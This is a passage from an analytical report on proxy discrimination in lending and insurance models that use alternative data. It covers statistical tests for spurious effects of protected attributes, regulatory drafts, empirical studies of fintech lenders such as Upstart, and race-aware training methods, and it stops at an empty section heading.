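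This approach is hard to apply to a pattern across hundreds of bank transactions, because such a pattern conveys no message to anyone. It also addresses a legal and moral question, whether a lender should be liable for using postcodes, while hidden confounding raises the empirical question of how much of a postcode's weight in the model is spurious. The answer to the empirical question doesn't depend on whether anyone calls the postcode a proxy.

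### Comparing coefficients with and without the attribute

The coefficient-shift test is the most direct way to estimate the spurious part. An analyst fits one regression without the protected attribute and another with it, then compares the variable's coefficients. In case Z, the shopping signal's coefficient falls from 6.3 points to 3, and this 3.3-point shift matches the omitted-variable formula. In case P, it falls from 4.2 points to zero.

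The test goes back at least to a 2007 study of car insurance by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Insurers used scores based on customers' credit records to predict claims, and critics suspected that the scores worked by standing in for race or income. Tschantz notes that the FTC called this possibility omitted-variable bias. The FTC found that the scores still predicted claims after it controlled for race, ethnicity and income, and concluded that they acted as a proxy only to a small extent.

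A shift in a variable's coefficient when group membership is added to the model does not always mean that the variable is a proxy in the ordinary sense. Suppose half of group 1 and a quarter of group 0 are in financial trouble, and that 20% of people in trouble default, compared with 2% of everyone else. A low-balance warning appears in the bank records of 80% of the people in trouble and 20% of the rest, whatever their group. Race thus affects the warning only through creditworthiness. Yet the warning's coefficient falls from 10.4 points to 9.9 when group membership is added because, as with credit scores, group membership provides some information about financial trouble that the warning misses.

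The choice of model matters too. Tschantz considers two identical variables that predict an outcome. Ridge regression, a common method that discourages large coefficients, gives either variable a coefficient of 1 when it is used alone and gives each 0.5 when both are included. An auditor could conclude that either variable is a proxy for the other, depending on which one they add second. Many machine-learning models have no single coefficient for each variable, so an auditor must instead compare predictions or measures of the variable's influence.

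#### The insurance rules in Colorado and New York

Colorado came close to requiring a version of this test. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, released in September 2023, applied to life insurers that use outside data such as credit scores, education, and purchasing or social media habits. Insurers would first estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums between groups, with the option of controlling for policy type, coverage amount, age, gender and tobacco use.

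A statistically significant gap of at least 5 percentage points in approvals, or 5% in premiums, would trigger the coefficient test. The insurer would fit two regressions to its decisions, both using all its variables, and add estimated race to the second. If the coefficient of any outside variable showed "any difference" between the two, the rule would deem that variable unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer would have to fix the problem.

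That standard is far too sensitive, because coefficients almost always change a little when an analyst adds a variable. The low-balance warning would not pass. The test may also miss proxies entirely, because its regressions explain the insurer's decisions and not its customers' claims. Suppose a lender sets prices in proportion to the blind model's predictions in case Z, so that price depends only on the shopping signal. Adding group membership to a regression of price on the signal would not change the signal's coefficient, so the signal would pass the test even though more than half of its effect is spurious. The coefficient shifts to 3 points only in a regression that explains who defaulted.

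When an auditor runs a regression on prices, a coefficient can still shift if the regression does not reproduce the company's formula. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) examined car insurance quotes from 34 Illinois companies across 923 zip codes, all for the same hypothetical driver. They regressed price on the zip code's past insurance losses and whether it was in Chicago. They then added an indicator for zip codes where at least half of the residents were not white, and measured how much the coefficient for losses changed.

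They also corrected a mistake in the usual significance test. Auditors commonly treat the two coefficients as independent and add their variances. But both coefficients come from the same prices, so they tend to err in the same direction. Writing b′ for the coefficient without the attribute and b for the one with it, the correct formula is

Var(b′ − b) = Var(b′) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(b′, b)

Leaving out the last term made the standard error about twelve times too large on average. With the usual formula, none of the 34 companies showed a significant shift, but with the correct one, all 34 did. Huang and Hooker also required a shift of at least 10%, a threshold they describe as their own judgment. Sixteen companies exceeded it, with shifts of up to 22%.

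Quotes in mostly minority zip codes were $34 to $158 a year higher than in white zip codes with similar losses. The first regression attributed part of that difference to losses, but it would be odd to conclude that past insurance losses are a proxy for race. The result is good evidence of a price gap that the available risk data do not explain, though it does not identify which of the companies' actual rating factors caused the gap.

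Huang and Hooker write that Colorado and New York now require firms to show that their pricing systems don't discriminate, but Colorado has not adopted its testing rule. The life insurers' trade association presented a rival draft in June 2024, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). In June 2026 the state reissued a bulletin confirming that life, car and health insurers need not describe quantitative testing in their annual reports until the state adopts standards (ResourcePro, *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*). These insurers must still follow the state's broader rules on governance and risk management.

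New York gave insurers more freedom in a July 2024 circular letter. The state expects them to check whether outside data or AI systems affect a protected group disproportionately and, if so, whether there is a legitimate explanation and a less discriminatory alternative. It suggests several statistics but treats none as decisive.

### The input accountability test

Bartlett, Morse, Wallace and Stanton propose a stricter test in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*. It has three steps:

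1. Choose the target, which is the trait that justifies the decision. For a lender, this is creditworthiness.
2. Regress the variable on the target, and keep the residual, which is the part of the variable that the target does not explain.
3. Check whether the residual is correlated with the protected attribute. If it is, the variable fails.

For a variable V, the two regressions are

V = a + bW + e

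e = c + dA + u

where e is the residual and u is whatever remains. The variable passes if d is zero.

For example, an employer that needs strong workers might prefer tall applicants because taller people are stronger on average. But among equally strong people, men tend to be taller than women, so the part of height that strength does not explain is correlated with sex. A height requirement would therefore exclude women who are strong enough for the job, so the employer should test strength instead.

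The test identifies variables that would penalize members of one group who are just as creditworthy as members of another. The shopping signal clearly fails if the lender uses repayment as the target. In case Z, among people who repaid, 59% of group 1 but only 19% of group 0 had the signal. The signal fails by nearly the same margin in case P, so the test does not show whether a variable has its own effect on default or how much of its weight is spurious.

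The main practical difficulty is that lenders cannot observe creditworthiness. Repayment is a poor substitute because many people in financial trouble still repay, so a test based on it can reject a variable that reflects only creditworthiness. The low-balance warning would pass the test if the lender knew who was in trouble, because it is equally common in both groups among people in the same situation. It fails when the target is repayment, because 47% of group 1 borrowers who repaid had the warning, compared with 33% in group 0. The rates differ because a larger share of the group 1 borrowers who repaid were in trouble.

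### The distributional proxy test

Sharma, who works at Upstart, published a test in November 2026 that needs no repayment records. It finds the value or range of a variable where members of a group are most concentrated. For a yes-or-no variable, the analyst calculates the group's share among people with each answer. For a numerical variable such as income, the analyst might divide people into ten equal ranges and take the highest share. Narrower ranges reveal smaller clusters but produce more false alarms, so Sharma recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval.

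The test marks the variable as a proxy if that share reaches a threshold, T. A fixed threshold would treat groups unequally. For a group that makes up half of the population, a 95% share means that the value is 19 times as common among members as among non-members. For a group that makes up 3%, it would have to be about 614 times as common. Sharma therefore fixes this ratio, B, which statisticians call a Bayes factor. The odds that a person with the value belongs to the group are B times the odds for the whole population. With π for the group's share of the population, this gives

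T = B × π / (1 − π + B × π)

If B is 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half of the population but 37% for a group that makes up 3%. When lenders have only estimates of race, Sharma lowers the threshold to allow for errors.

#### Results on artificial and public data

In the first experiment, Sharma created artificial variables for 10,000 people, a fifth of whom belonged to the group. For one variable, membership became steadily more likely as the value rose. For another, members were concentrated in a tenth of the range, near the middle. The last was a trait only 1% of people had. With B at 19, the threshold was 82.6%.

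| True strength of link | Measure | Steady rise | Pocket in the middle | Rare trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Highest group share | 81% | 78% | 74% |
| 19 | Correlation | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 40 | Highest group share | 89% | 86% | 85% |
| 40 | Correlation | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The highest group share was similar for all three variables, but correlation almost completely missed the concentration of group members at middle values. Variables with a true strength of 19 should have been at the threshold, but their average estimates all fell below it, so the test may fail to flag some borderline proxies.

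Sharma then applied the test to the Adult census data, again with B at 19. The test flagged the obvious proxies "husband" for men and "wife" for women. It also flagged work in private households, where 94% of the workers were women. Nine countries of origin counted as proxies for Asian and Pacific Islander people. Japan was one of them, although only 58% of the people from Japan in the data were in that group, because the group made up just 3% of the data and its threshold was therefore 38%. Mutual information, which measures average association, was higher for the United States than for any of those nine countries. Only 1% of people from the United States were in the group, but the data included so many people from the United States that they dominated the average.

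Sharma tested whether education was a proxy for race in a data set on Californians' incomes in 2018. People whom the census listed as "some other race" made up 11.7% of the data but about 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Sharma set B at 3, which put the threshold at 28%, so education counted as a proxy. If B had been 19, the threshold would have been 72%, far too high for education to count. Removing education from a model that predicted high income reduced its AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Sharma proposes altering such variables instead of removing them.

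#### What the test leaves out

In the two-group example, the shopping signal is three times as common in group 1 as in group 0, so B is 3 and three quarters of the people with the signal belong to group 1. That is well below the 95% threshold for a B of 19, so the signal passes, although more than half of its effect is spurious. Even with a threshold of exactly 75%, which corresponds to a B of 3, the signal would pass if the lender compared the lower end of the confidence interval, about 72%, with the threshold.

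A much stronger signal can also pass the test. If it were present in 90% of group 1 and 5% of group 0, B would be 18. With the same 8-point residual gap in default rates, the spurious part would be 6.8 points, more than twice the signal's own effect of 3 points. But the test would reject a signal that identified the group perfectly even if there were no residual gap and therefore no spurious effect. These errors occur because the test measures only one factor in the omitted-variable formula, the link between the variable and the group, and leaves out the other, the residual gap.

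Sharma does not recommend 19 as a general standard. Lenders would choose B themselves, perhaps by calculating it for variables already widely accepted, such as credit scores. This leaves much of the judgment to companies with an interest in keeping useful variables. Upstart, which uses applicants' education in its lending model, funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

The test also examines one variable at a time, a limit that Sharma acknowledges. The weak signals that together reveal a person's group are each present in 55% of one group and 45% of the other, so each has a B of only about 1.2. All of them would pass the test at any plausible setting.

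### Four kinds of data

Whether a variable that lenders use counts as a proxy depends on the definition. In the table, A is race for every variable except length of credit history, for which A is age. The entries are judgments based on how the variables work, because no single study has applied all the definitions to all four variables.

| Definition of a proxy | Postcode | Historically Black college | Length of credit history | Bank cash flow |
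|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated with A | Yes | Weakly | Yes | Probably |
| Can recreate A | In segregated areas | Yes | For long histories | Balances poorly, payments better |
| Predicts default only through A | No | Probably not | No | No, except for some payments |
| On a causal path through a labeled proxy | If the analyst labels it | If the analyst labels it | If the analyst labels it | If the analyst labels it |
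| Associated with A both ways and used by the model | Often | Weakly | Often | For some payments |

Postcodes vary so much in racial makeup that classifying the whole variable as a proxy or not is not very informative. If 12% of a lender's applicants are Black, a postcode where 90% are Black has a B of 66, and one where half are Black has a B of about 7. At a threshold of 19, Sharma's test would flag only the first. Many Black applicants may live in postcodes like the second, and a blind model can still assign them some spurious risk.

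The spurious part may even reverse the sign of the effect for a historically Black college. Suppose the default rate is 5% for other applicants and 10% for Black applicants, and attending the college lowers anyone's rate by 2 percentage points. Because about 85% of attendees are Black, the attendees' overall default rate is 7.2%, compared with 5.6% for everyone else. A blind model with no other data would treat the college as a sign of higher risk, although attending it lowers risk. The coefficient-shift test would reveal this, because the college's coefficient would change from +1.6 to −2 percentage points. The Federal Reserve economists' definition would not count the college as a proxy, because it has a real effect.

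Length of credit history is part of the traditional credit file, and it reveals age better than most alternative data reveals race. Someone with a 40-year history is almost certainly close to 60 or older. Lenders and regulators accept the variable anyway, partly because it helps predict repayment and partly because the law is more lenient about age. A credit-scoring system may use age itself, as long as age does not count against applicants who are 62 or older. Sharma suggests trimming the variable. A cap at 20 years, for example, would hide the difference between a 45-year-old and a 70-year-old but keep the more useful difference between a new borrower and an established one.

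Lam classifies bank cash flow as a non-proxy. For balances and overdrafts, this is a reasonable first approximation, since race probably affects them mostly through income and wealth, which are part of a person's ability to repay. But they may be less clean measures of that ability than Lam's graph implies. Two customers with the same finances can have different overdraft records if their banks have different fees and rules, and people in different neighborhoods may not have the same choice of banks.

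Bank records also list whom the customer pays, which is the bigger problem. Payments to a church, a hair salon, a college or relatives abroad can reveal race, religion or national origin, and some of them may have no effect on creditworthiness. A model that uses individual transactions, or spending categories derived from them, can therefore contain the same shopping signal that Lam would treat as Z or P if it came from a retailer. In the invented examples, controlling for group membership barely changes the coefficient of the low-balance warning, from 10.4 points to 9.9, but cuts that of the shopping signal by more than half, even though both would come from the same bank account.

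## What studies of lenders have found

To measure how much of a variable's weight is spurious, researchers need each borrower's alternative data, repayment record and protected attribute. American lenders outside the mortgage market generally may not ask applicants their race, so few data sets contain all three. Most studies of real lenders instead measure outcomes such as how well a model predicts default or how many people it approves.

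### How well alternative data predicts default

A German online furniture shop provides the best-known evidence that trivial data can predict default. The shop sends goods first and gives customers 14 days to pay, so each sale resembles a short loan. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018) studied 270,399 of its purchases from October 2015 to December 2016. They used ten "digital footprint" variables, which customers create by visiting the site and registering. A customer counted as defaulting if the shop passed the debt to a collection agency after three unsuccessful reminders.

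| Customers with a credit score | Default rate |
|---|---|
| All | 0.94% |
| Using an Apple mobile system (iOS) | 1.07% |
| Using Android | 1.79% |
| With a T-Online email address | 0.51% |
| With a Yahoo email address | 1.96% |
| Ordering at night | 1.97% |
| Mistyping their email address | 5.09% |
| Using a Mac and T-Online | 0.36% |
| Using Android and Yahoo | 4.30% |

T-Online is a relatively expensive internet service whose customers tend to be better off, and owning an Apple device is a good predictor of high income. Income can't be the whole reason these data predict default, though. Berg and colleagues separated the variables that cost money to change, such as the device, from those that don't, such as the time of purchase. The variables that don't cost money to change predicted default better, with an AUC of 0.67 against 0.61.

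The credit score alone had an AUC of 0.683, the footprint alone 0.696, and the two together 0.736. The correlation between the footprint and the credit score was only about 0.1, so the footprint added mostly new information. It also worked for the 15,591 purchases by customers with no credit score. On data that had not been used to fit the model, Berg and colleagues report an AUC of 0.688 for those customers and 0.683 for the rest. They wrote in drafts that footprints "equal or exceed" credit scores, but in the version published in 2020 they say only that footprints match them.

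*Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) makes a similar comparison for ordinary personal loans, using 770,523 loans that Upstart arranged between 2014 and early 2021. Carmichael works at Upstart, which supplied the data under an agreement meant to protect the authors' independence. A logistic regression on credit-file data had an AUC of about 0.60. Adding education, employment, loan purpose and device raised it to 0.64, and Upstart's machine-learning model reached 0.66. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the added data and one third from the more flexible method.

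Education was the most important nontraditional input. Among borrowers with similar credit files, Upstart's predicted default rate varied by up to 4.2 percentage points with level of education and by up to 4.7 points with the device or technology used. These effects are substantial relative to the average predicted rate of 22%.

Bank data added much less in the sample used by Zhao and Cochran, where most people had full credit files. It raised the AUC from 0.865 to 0.868 for their logistic model and from 0.883 to 0.885 for their machine-learning model. Models that used bank data alone reached 0.78 and 0.80. Bank data would therefore be a poor substitute for a full credit file, but useful for assessing someone who doesn't have one.

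FinRegLab's *Sharpening the Focus* (2025) covers more than 38,000 small-business loans from two fintech lenders. Cash-flow data improved predictions most for owners with low credit scores, especially those with young businesses. The improvement seemed to come from the owners' low scores, not the businesses' locations.

A variable can improve predictions without affecting repayment. In case P of the two-group example, the shopping signal has no effect on default, yet half of the defaulters have it, compared with 39% of the people who repay. A model that uses only this signal has an AUC of 0.556, compared with 0.5 for a model with no data. A researcher who saw only the AUC would conclude, correctly, that the shopping data was useful for ranking borrowers.

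### Approvals and interest rates

Di Maggio and colleagues compared Upstart's decisions with those of a traditional model that Upstart had developed in coordination with the CFPB. The traditional model used more than 1,400 credit-file variables, plus income and loan amount. It is a much tougher benchmark than the seven-input model behind Upstart's more recent claims. Each model set interest rates based on predicted risk and rejected applicants whose rate would exceed about 36%.

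The published version of Di Maggio and colleagues' *Invisible Primes* reports that Upstart approves 15% to 30% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models reject. This is the figure to use for access, because it covers the people whom the traditional model would have turned away. The paper's best-known figure, from the December 2022 draft, describes borrowers who already had an Upstart loan. According to the text of that draft, those with scores below 640 had a 70% probability of rejection under the traditional model, a figure given as 60% in the draft of ten months earlier. The December draft's abstract makes a different claim, that the traditional model would give low-score borrowers a "70% higher probability of being rejected."

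The people who gained tended to have thin credit files, advanced degrees and salaried jobs, and many would also have paid more under the traditional model. Applicants whom only the traditional model would have accepted lost out. They were older, had longer credit histories and were less likely to have been to college than those who gained. Age is a protected attribute, so fair-lending reviewers would want to examine this disparity, although younger people's shorter credit histories may explain much of it.

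Di Maggio and colleagues had only county-level data on race. They found larger gains in counties with more minority and foreign-born residents. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the people who gained in those counties could have been mostly white.

They also found that, a year later, applicants whom Upstart refused and another lender accepted were more likely to have defaulted on a credit card than Upstart's own borrowers. Upstart had evidently detected some risk that the other lenders missed or were willing to take, but this comparison can't show whether its reasons for refusing these applicants were spurious. In case P, too, the people whom a lender refuses because of the signal default more often than the people it accepts.

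The paper does test whether getting a loan had a causal effect on borrowers' finances. Upstart automatically refused anyone whose debt payments exceeded 50% of income. Comparing applicants just below and just above that limit suggested that getting a loan reduced later credit card defaults and improved credit scores. This comparison doesn't test whether education affects default.

On October 19, 2015, the German shop began adding digital footprints to the credit scores it already used for large purchases and for customers unknown to its first credit bureau. The acceptance rate then rose slightly, from 39.0% to 40.1%, while the default rate fell from 3.62% to 2.33%. Berg and colleagues call this a 42% reduction, but the two default rates give 36%. Customers with low credit scores and good footprints gained access to credit, while those with middling scores and poor footprints lost it. There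 was no comparison group, so some of the fall in defaults could have had other causes.

Zhao and Cochran's simulation gives the most detailed breakdown by group. The table shows the percentage of people each model would approve at a 3% cut-off. "Lower income" means $51,000 a year or less.

| Borrowers | Logistic, credit file | Logistic, with bank data | Machine learning, credit file | Machine learning, with bank data |
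|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower income | 40.3% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 42.0% |
| Higher income | 69.9% | 70.8% | 72.3% | 73.1% |
| Black and Hispanic | 56.7% | 56.7% | 60.2% | 60.7% |
| White | 69.0% | 69.6% | 71.5% | 71.9% |

Bank data increased approvals overall but reduced them for people with lower incomes. Zhao and Cochran stress that the models also approved fewer lower-income borrowers who went on to default. That is a benefit, but only about 5% of lower-income borrowers in the sample defaulted, so most of those who lost approval would have repaid.

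The effect of bank data on the racial approval gap depended on the modeling method. In the logistic models, adding bank data widened the gap between white borrowers and Black and Hispanic borrowers from 12.3 to 12.9 points. In the machine-learning models, the gap barely changed, from 11.3 to 11.2 points. Switching to machine learning helped Black and Hispanic borrowers more than adding bank data did under either method.

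Whether a model looks fairer can also depend on whether one compares approvals or interest rates. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared simple and machine-learning models on American mortgage records, using traditional inputs such as income, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. According to Zhao and Cochran's summary, the machine-learning models modestly increased acceptance in every group, and most of all for Black borrowers. But they also spread predicted risks more widely, and Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white borrowers to receive a substantially lower predicted risk. Interest rates based on those predictions would have differed more between groups.

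### Accuracy for men and women

A model can also be more accurate for one group than for another. In *Properties of Alternative Data for Fairer Credit Risk Predictions*, Lee and Yang (2024) studied 30,005 customers of a conglomerate in Asia and Africa that owns a credit card company and a supermarket chain. The conglomerate knew the customers' sex from its membership program. Only 14% were women, and 9.7% of the women defaulted, compared with 8.0% of the men.

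Lee and Yang first trained a model on credit scores, income, employment and number of dependents. Its AUC was 0.675 for men and 0.660 for women. They then added spending in each of 410 supermarket product categories, one at a time. About half of the categories narrowed the gap between men and women, a quarter widened it, and a quarter made no significant difference. Three categories reversed the gap, giving women the higher AUC.

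Spending on feminine hygiene products and on canned meat predicted a customer's sex about equally well, but hygiene spending widened the gap and canned meat spending narrowed it. A category's effect on the gap also depended on whether it predicted default better for women or for men. For example, if nearly all men bought cigarettes but the only women who did were in financial difficulty, cigarette purchases would help the lender predict default much more for women than for men.

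The two properties reinforced each other. Lee and Yang estimated that a difference in predictive value between the sexes had about twice as much influence in a category that raised the AUC for guessing sex by 0.04 as in one that revealed nothing about sex. A model that isn't given a person's sex can treat the same purchase differently for men and women only if its inputs help it tell them apart.

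This is a useful correction to the idea that a strong proxy always harms the disadvantaged group. But Lee and Yang did not simulate lending decisions, and their measure can miss hidden confounding altogether. An AUC calculated within a group shows how well the model ranks its members against each other, so it doesn't change if the model overstates every member's risk by the same amount. In case P, the signal is unrelated to default within each group, so the AUC is 0.5 for both and the accuracy gap is zero. Yet with a 10% cut-off, the model would refuse group 1 three times as often as group 0.

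Lee and Yang had every customer's purchases, repayment records and sex, so they could have run a coefficient-shift test, but they were studying a different question. The test would have measured how much each product's weight changed when they added sex to the model.

### Attempts to separate the group from the signal

Berg and colleagues came closer to such a test. When they added age, sex, region, date, order size and type of furniture to a model that already contained the digital footprint and the credit score, the weights on most footprint variables hardly changed.

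Sex had no significant effect on default once the other variables were in the model. The omitted-variable formula then implies that none of the footprint's effect comes from confounding by sex. However, German credit scores may use sex, age and address, so the score could already reflect a difference in default between men and women.

Age mattered more, because T-Online's customers tend to be older and older customers defaulted somewhat less. When Berg and colleagues added all their controls together, the weight on having a T-Online address shrank from −0.35 to −0.27. If age was responsible, it accounted for nearly a quarter of the email address's apparent effect, but the shift cannot be assigned to age alone because the controls were not added separately. They had no data on ethnicity or migration background, and their regional controls covered areas too broad to stand in for either.

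FinRegLab's 2019 research used data from six nonbank lenders to examine whether cash-flow data predicts default within demographic groups (Flourish Ventures, *Six lender study finds cash flow data useful for extending credit*). According to Zhao and Cochran, cash flow seemed to predict default about equally well for borrowers who probably belonged to different groups. This is good evidence against case P, in which a variable has no predictive power within a group. It does not rule out case Z, in which the variable predicts default within both groups but still gets too much weight.

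Zhao and Cochran's 2025 study of consumers used credit bureau codes for race, bank data and repayment records. They did not report a coefficient-shift test, but one can roughly estimate the residual gap between groups from the default rates they reported.

| Past credit history | Black and Hispanic default rate | White default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recent serious problems | 9.52% | 9.56% |
| Older serious problems | 3.74% | 3.38% |
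| No serious problems | 1.08% | 0.66% |
| **All** | 2.89% | 1.92% |

The overall gap in default rates is 0.97 percentage points. If white borrowers had the same mix of credit histories as Black and Hispanic borrowers, their default rate would be 2.54%, and the gap would shrink to 0.35 points. By the formula, even a yes-or-no variable that identified race perfectly could then capture only about 0.35 points of spurious risk on average, far below the 8-point gap in the invented example. Among people with clean records, though, the gap is 0.42 points, which isn't trivial compared with a white default rate of 0.66%.

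A full credit file holds much more information than three broad categories and might explain more of the gap. But the sample contained few people with thin files, for whom the unexplained gap is likely to be larger. It also included only people who had managed to open an account.

Fuster and colleagues made the most direct attempt to separate two ways a machine-learning model can outperform a simple one. The first is flexibility, or finding real patterns that a simple formula misses. For example, a fall in income might matter much more for a poor household than for a rich one. The second is "triangulation," or reconstructing race from combinations of permitted inputs.

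They tested whether machine learning owed its advantage to flexibility or to inferring race by giving the simple model race as an input. If inferring race explained the advantage, the simple model should have caught up. It improved only a little, and they attributed the unequal effects of the new technology primarily to flexibility.

That is reassuring about mortgage models with a short list of traditional inputs, which are only loosely correlated with race, but it can't be extended to models that use data about an applicant's college, shopping and phone. Even when adding race improves accuracy only slightly, individual inputs may have the wrong weights, because an input can capture some of race's predictive power while the model's overall ranking of borrowers barely changes.

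### Disputes over applicants' colleges

The sharpest public disputes have been about lenders' use of education data. For *Educational Redlining* (2020), the Student Borrower Protection Center, an American advocacy group, requested quotes from Upstart for hypothetical applicants who differed only in the college they had attended. On a five-year, $30,000 loan, a graduate of Howard University, which is historically Black, would have paid about $3,500 more than a graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State University, which has many Hispanic students, would have paid about $1,700 more.

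Changing one detail at a time is a sound way to test whether it affects a price, and the quotes showed that the college did. But three colleges are too few to establish a pattern across historically Black or Hispanic-serving institutions. The test also had no repayment data. Graduates of the three colleges might repay at different rates because of their later earnings, racial differences in family wealth, or both, and the quotes would be the same in each case.

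Upstart rejected the charge of discrimination and pointed to the model tests it had reported to the CFPB. The agency had compared the model's approvals and interest rates with those of the traditional benchmark and, as Di Maggio and colleagues describe, found nothing that called for action at the time. In its letter, the agency expressly declined to endorse any particular variable. In 2022, Upstart asked to end the arrangement when it wanted to add many new variables and the CFPB needed time to review them.

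After senators questioned the company in 2020, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by the test scores of their incoming students and changed how its model treated colleges that mainly serve minorities. That December, it agreed with the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to have Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, review its lending. The review was voluntary and did not result from a ruling that Upstart had broken the law.

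Relman Colfax found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants considerably less often than white applicants, but it did not find that any input was a close proxy for race. Both findings can be true because a variable like the signal in case Z can contribute to a disparity and have a large spurious weight while predicting race poorly. The firm also identified alternative models with smaller disparities. By its final report in 2024, it and Upstart had not agreed on whether the company should accept some loss of accuracy to adopt one.

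The case against Earnest, a student loan company, concerned a different use of education. In July 2025, Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the attorney general of Massachusetts. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's underwriting used the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who default on federal loans within about three years of starting repayment. This allegedly put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage in approvals and loan terms, and Earnest allegedly failed to test its models for such effects. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest settled without admitting the allegations, so no court ruled on them.

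A cohort default rate is especially exposed to confounding because it averages other people's defaults. Suppose that 15% of group 1 and 5% of group 0 default wherever they study. A college where 90% of students belong to group 1 will have a default rate of 14%, and one where 10% do will have a rate of 6%. The colleges have no effect on repayment, but a lender using these rates would treat all graduates of the first college, including those in group 0, whose risk is 5%, as more than twice as risky as graduates of the second.

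Colleges differ in teaching, cost and graduates' job prospects, so part of the difference between their default rates presumably reflects the colleges themselves. Comparing applicants of the same race from colleges with different default rates would show how much. A disparate impact claim doesn't require that comparison, and the settlement did not include one.

### What a gain in access can hide

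| Evidence | What it compared | Protected attribute known for each person | Can it separate a spurious effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues | Default predictions with and without footprints | Age and sex | Partly, for age and sex |
| Di Maggio and colleagues | Upstart's decisions and a traditional model's | Age, but not race | No |
| Zhao and Cochran | Models with and without bank data | Race | Not as analyzed |
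| Lee and Yang | Accuracy for men and women | Sex | Not as analyzed |
| Fuster and colleagues | Simple and flexible mortgage models | Race | Partly, for traditional inputs |
| Student Borrower Protection Center | Quotes for graduates of three colleges | None | No |

The studies agree most about financial payment data, which usually improves predictions and often widens access to credit, especially for people whom credit files describe poorly. This holds outside the United States too. In *Fintech Lending and Cashless Payments*, Ghosh, Vallée and Zeng (2026) found that small Indian businesses that relied more on digital payments were more likely to get a loan, paid less for it and defaulted less often. In *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, Blumenstock, Chioda and colleagues (2026) found that transactions through a delivery app predicted default among Mexican borrowers who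 had no credit record.

Studies of lenders disagree about who benefits. Di Maggio and colleagues report the largest gains among people with low credit scores, while approvals fell for lower-income borrowers in Zhao and Cochran's simulation. These results may be compatible, since some people, such as recent graduates, can have low scores but good salaries. Studies also disagree about whether better methods can make up for poor data. According to Zhao and Cochran's summary, Blattner and Nelson concluded that machine learning did little to close the gaps that sparse and unreliable credit files create for low-income and minority borrowers. Albanesi and Vamossy, however, found that a machine-learning model built on credit files assessed most minority borrowers more favorably than a commercial credit score did.

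None of these studies estimates how much of the weight given to an American borrower's college, phone or shopping comes from race, although Lam's experiment with a mortgage survey attempts a similar separation. Evidence of wider access to credit can't provide that estimate. In case P, a lender with a 9% cut-off would refuse all 2,000 people without the shopping signal, because everyone's predicted risk would be 10%. With the signal, the predicted risk would fall to 8.3% for the 1,200 people who don't shop at the chain, and they would get loans.

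Access has risen from zero to 60% overall, with 40% of group 1 and 80% of group 0 accepted, and the model predicts default better than before. But the signal's entire effect is spurious. The lender still refuses 200 people in group 0 because they shop where group 1 shops, even though their risk is 5%, the same as that of the 800 people in group 0 it accepts.

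## Training with the protected attribute and predicting without it

A blind model gives the shopping signal too much weight. Developers can correct this by adding each past borrower's group to the training data. The group variable then accounts for the difference in default rates between the groups, and the signal's weight reflects only its own effect.

A lender that used this model unchanged would be judging applicants by race. The lender therefore uses an adjusted model, which assigns every applicant the same value of race when making predictions or averages the predictions over all values of race. *Challenges to eliminating protected characteristics from credit decisions* (2021) describes the algorithm as "race aware" in training but without access to the race of the person it assesses.

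### Two formulas

Write r(x, z, a) for the default risk that the trained model predicts for someone in group a with traditional data x and alternative data z:

r(x, z, a) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x, Z = z, A = a)

One version of the adjusted model fixes A at a single value, a′, for everyone:

fixed risk = r(x, z, a′)

The other version averages over the groups, using each group's share of all borrowers, π(a), as its weight:

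averaged risk = Σ π(a) × r(x, z, a)

A blind model also amounts to an average over the groups, but its weights depend on the applicant's data:

blind risk = Σ π(a | x, z) × r(x, z, a)

Here π(a | x, z) is group a's share of the people who have the same data as the applicant. The spurious effect enters through these weights. Three quarters of the people with the shopping signal belong to group 1, so in case Z the blind prediction for them is 0.75 × 16% + 0.25 × 8% = 14%. The averaged prediction instead weights each group by its share of all borrowers, which is half, and gives 0.5 × 16% + 0.5 × 8% = 12%. In insurance, Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich (2022) used the same change of weights to define a discrimination-free price.

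### The two-group example completed

| Model in case Z | Risk without signal | Risk with signal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 7.7% | 14% | 6.3 points |
| Averaged over A | 9% | 12% | 3 points |
| A fixed at group 0 | 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| A fixed at group 1 | 13% | 16% | 3 points |

Every adjusted version restores the signal's own effect of 3 points. In case P, where the signal has no effect, the averaged model predicts 10% for everyone.

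The versions differ in the level of risk they predict. The averaged model predicts 204 defaults among the 2,000 borrowers, which is the actual number. With A fixed at group 0, the model predicts only 124, so the lender would have to add 4 percentage points to every prediction or lower its cut-off by the same amount.

Removing the spurious part doesn't necessarily change who gets a loan. With a cut-off of 10%, a lender would refuse the same 800 people under the blind and averaged models. But prices would change, because predicted risk falls from 14% to 12% for people with the signal and rises from 7.7% to 9% for the rest.

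The blind and adjusted models can approve different borrowers when they use other information alongside the signal. Suppose a recent late payment adds 4 points to anyone's risk and is equally common in all four kinds of borrower in the example. The blind model adds 6.3 points for the signal and 4 for a late payment, so it ranks a customer of the chain who pays on time as riskier than someone who shops elsewhere and pays late. The adjusted model reverses that order because it adds only 3 points for the signal and still adds 4 for a late payment.

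### Where the method comes from

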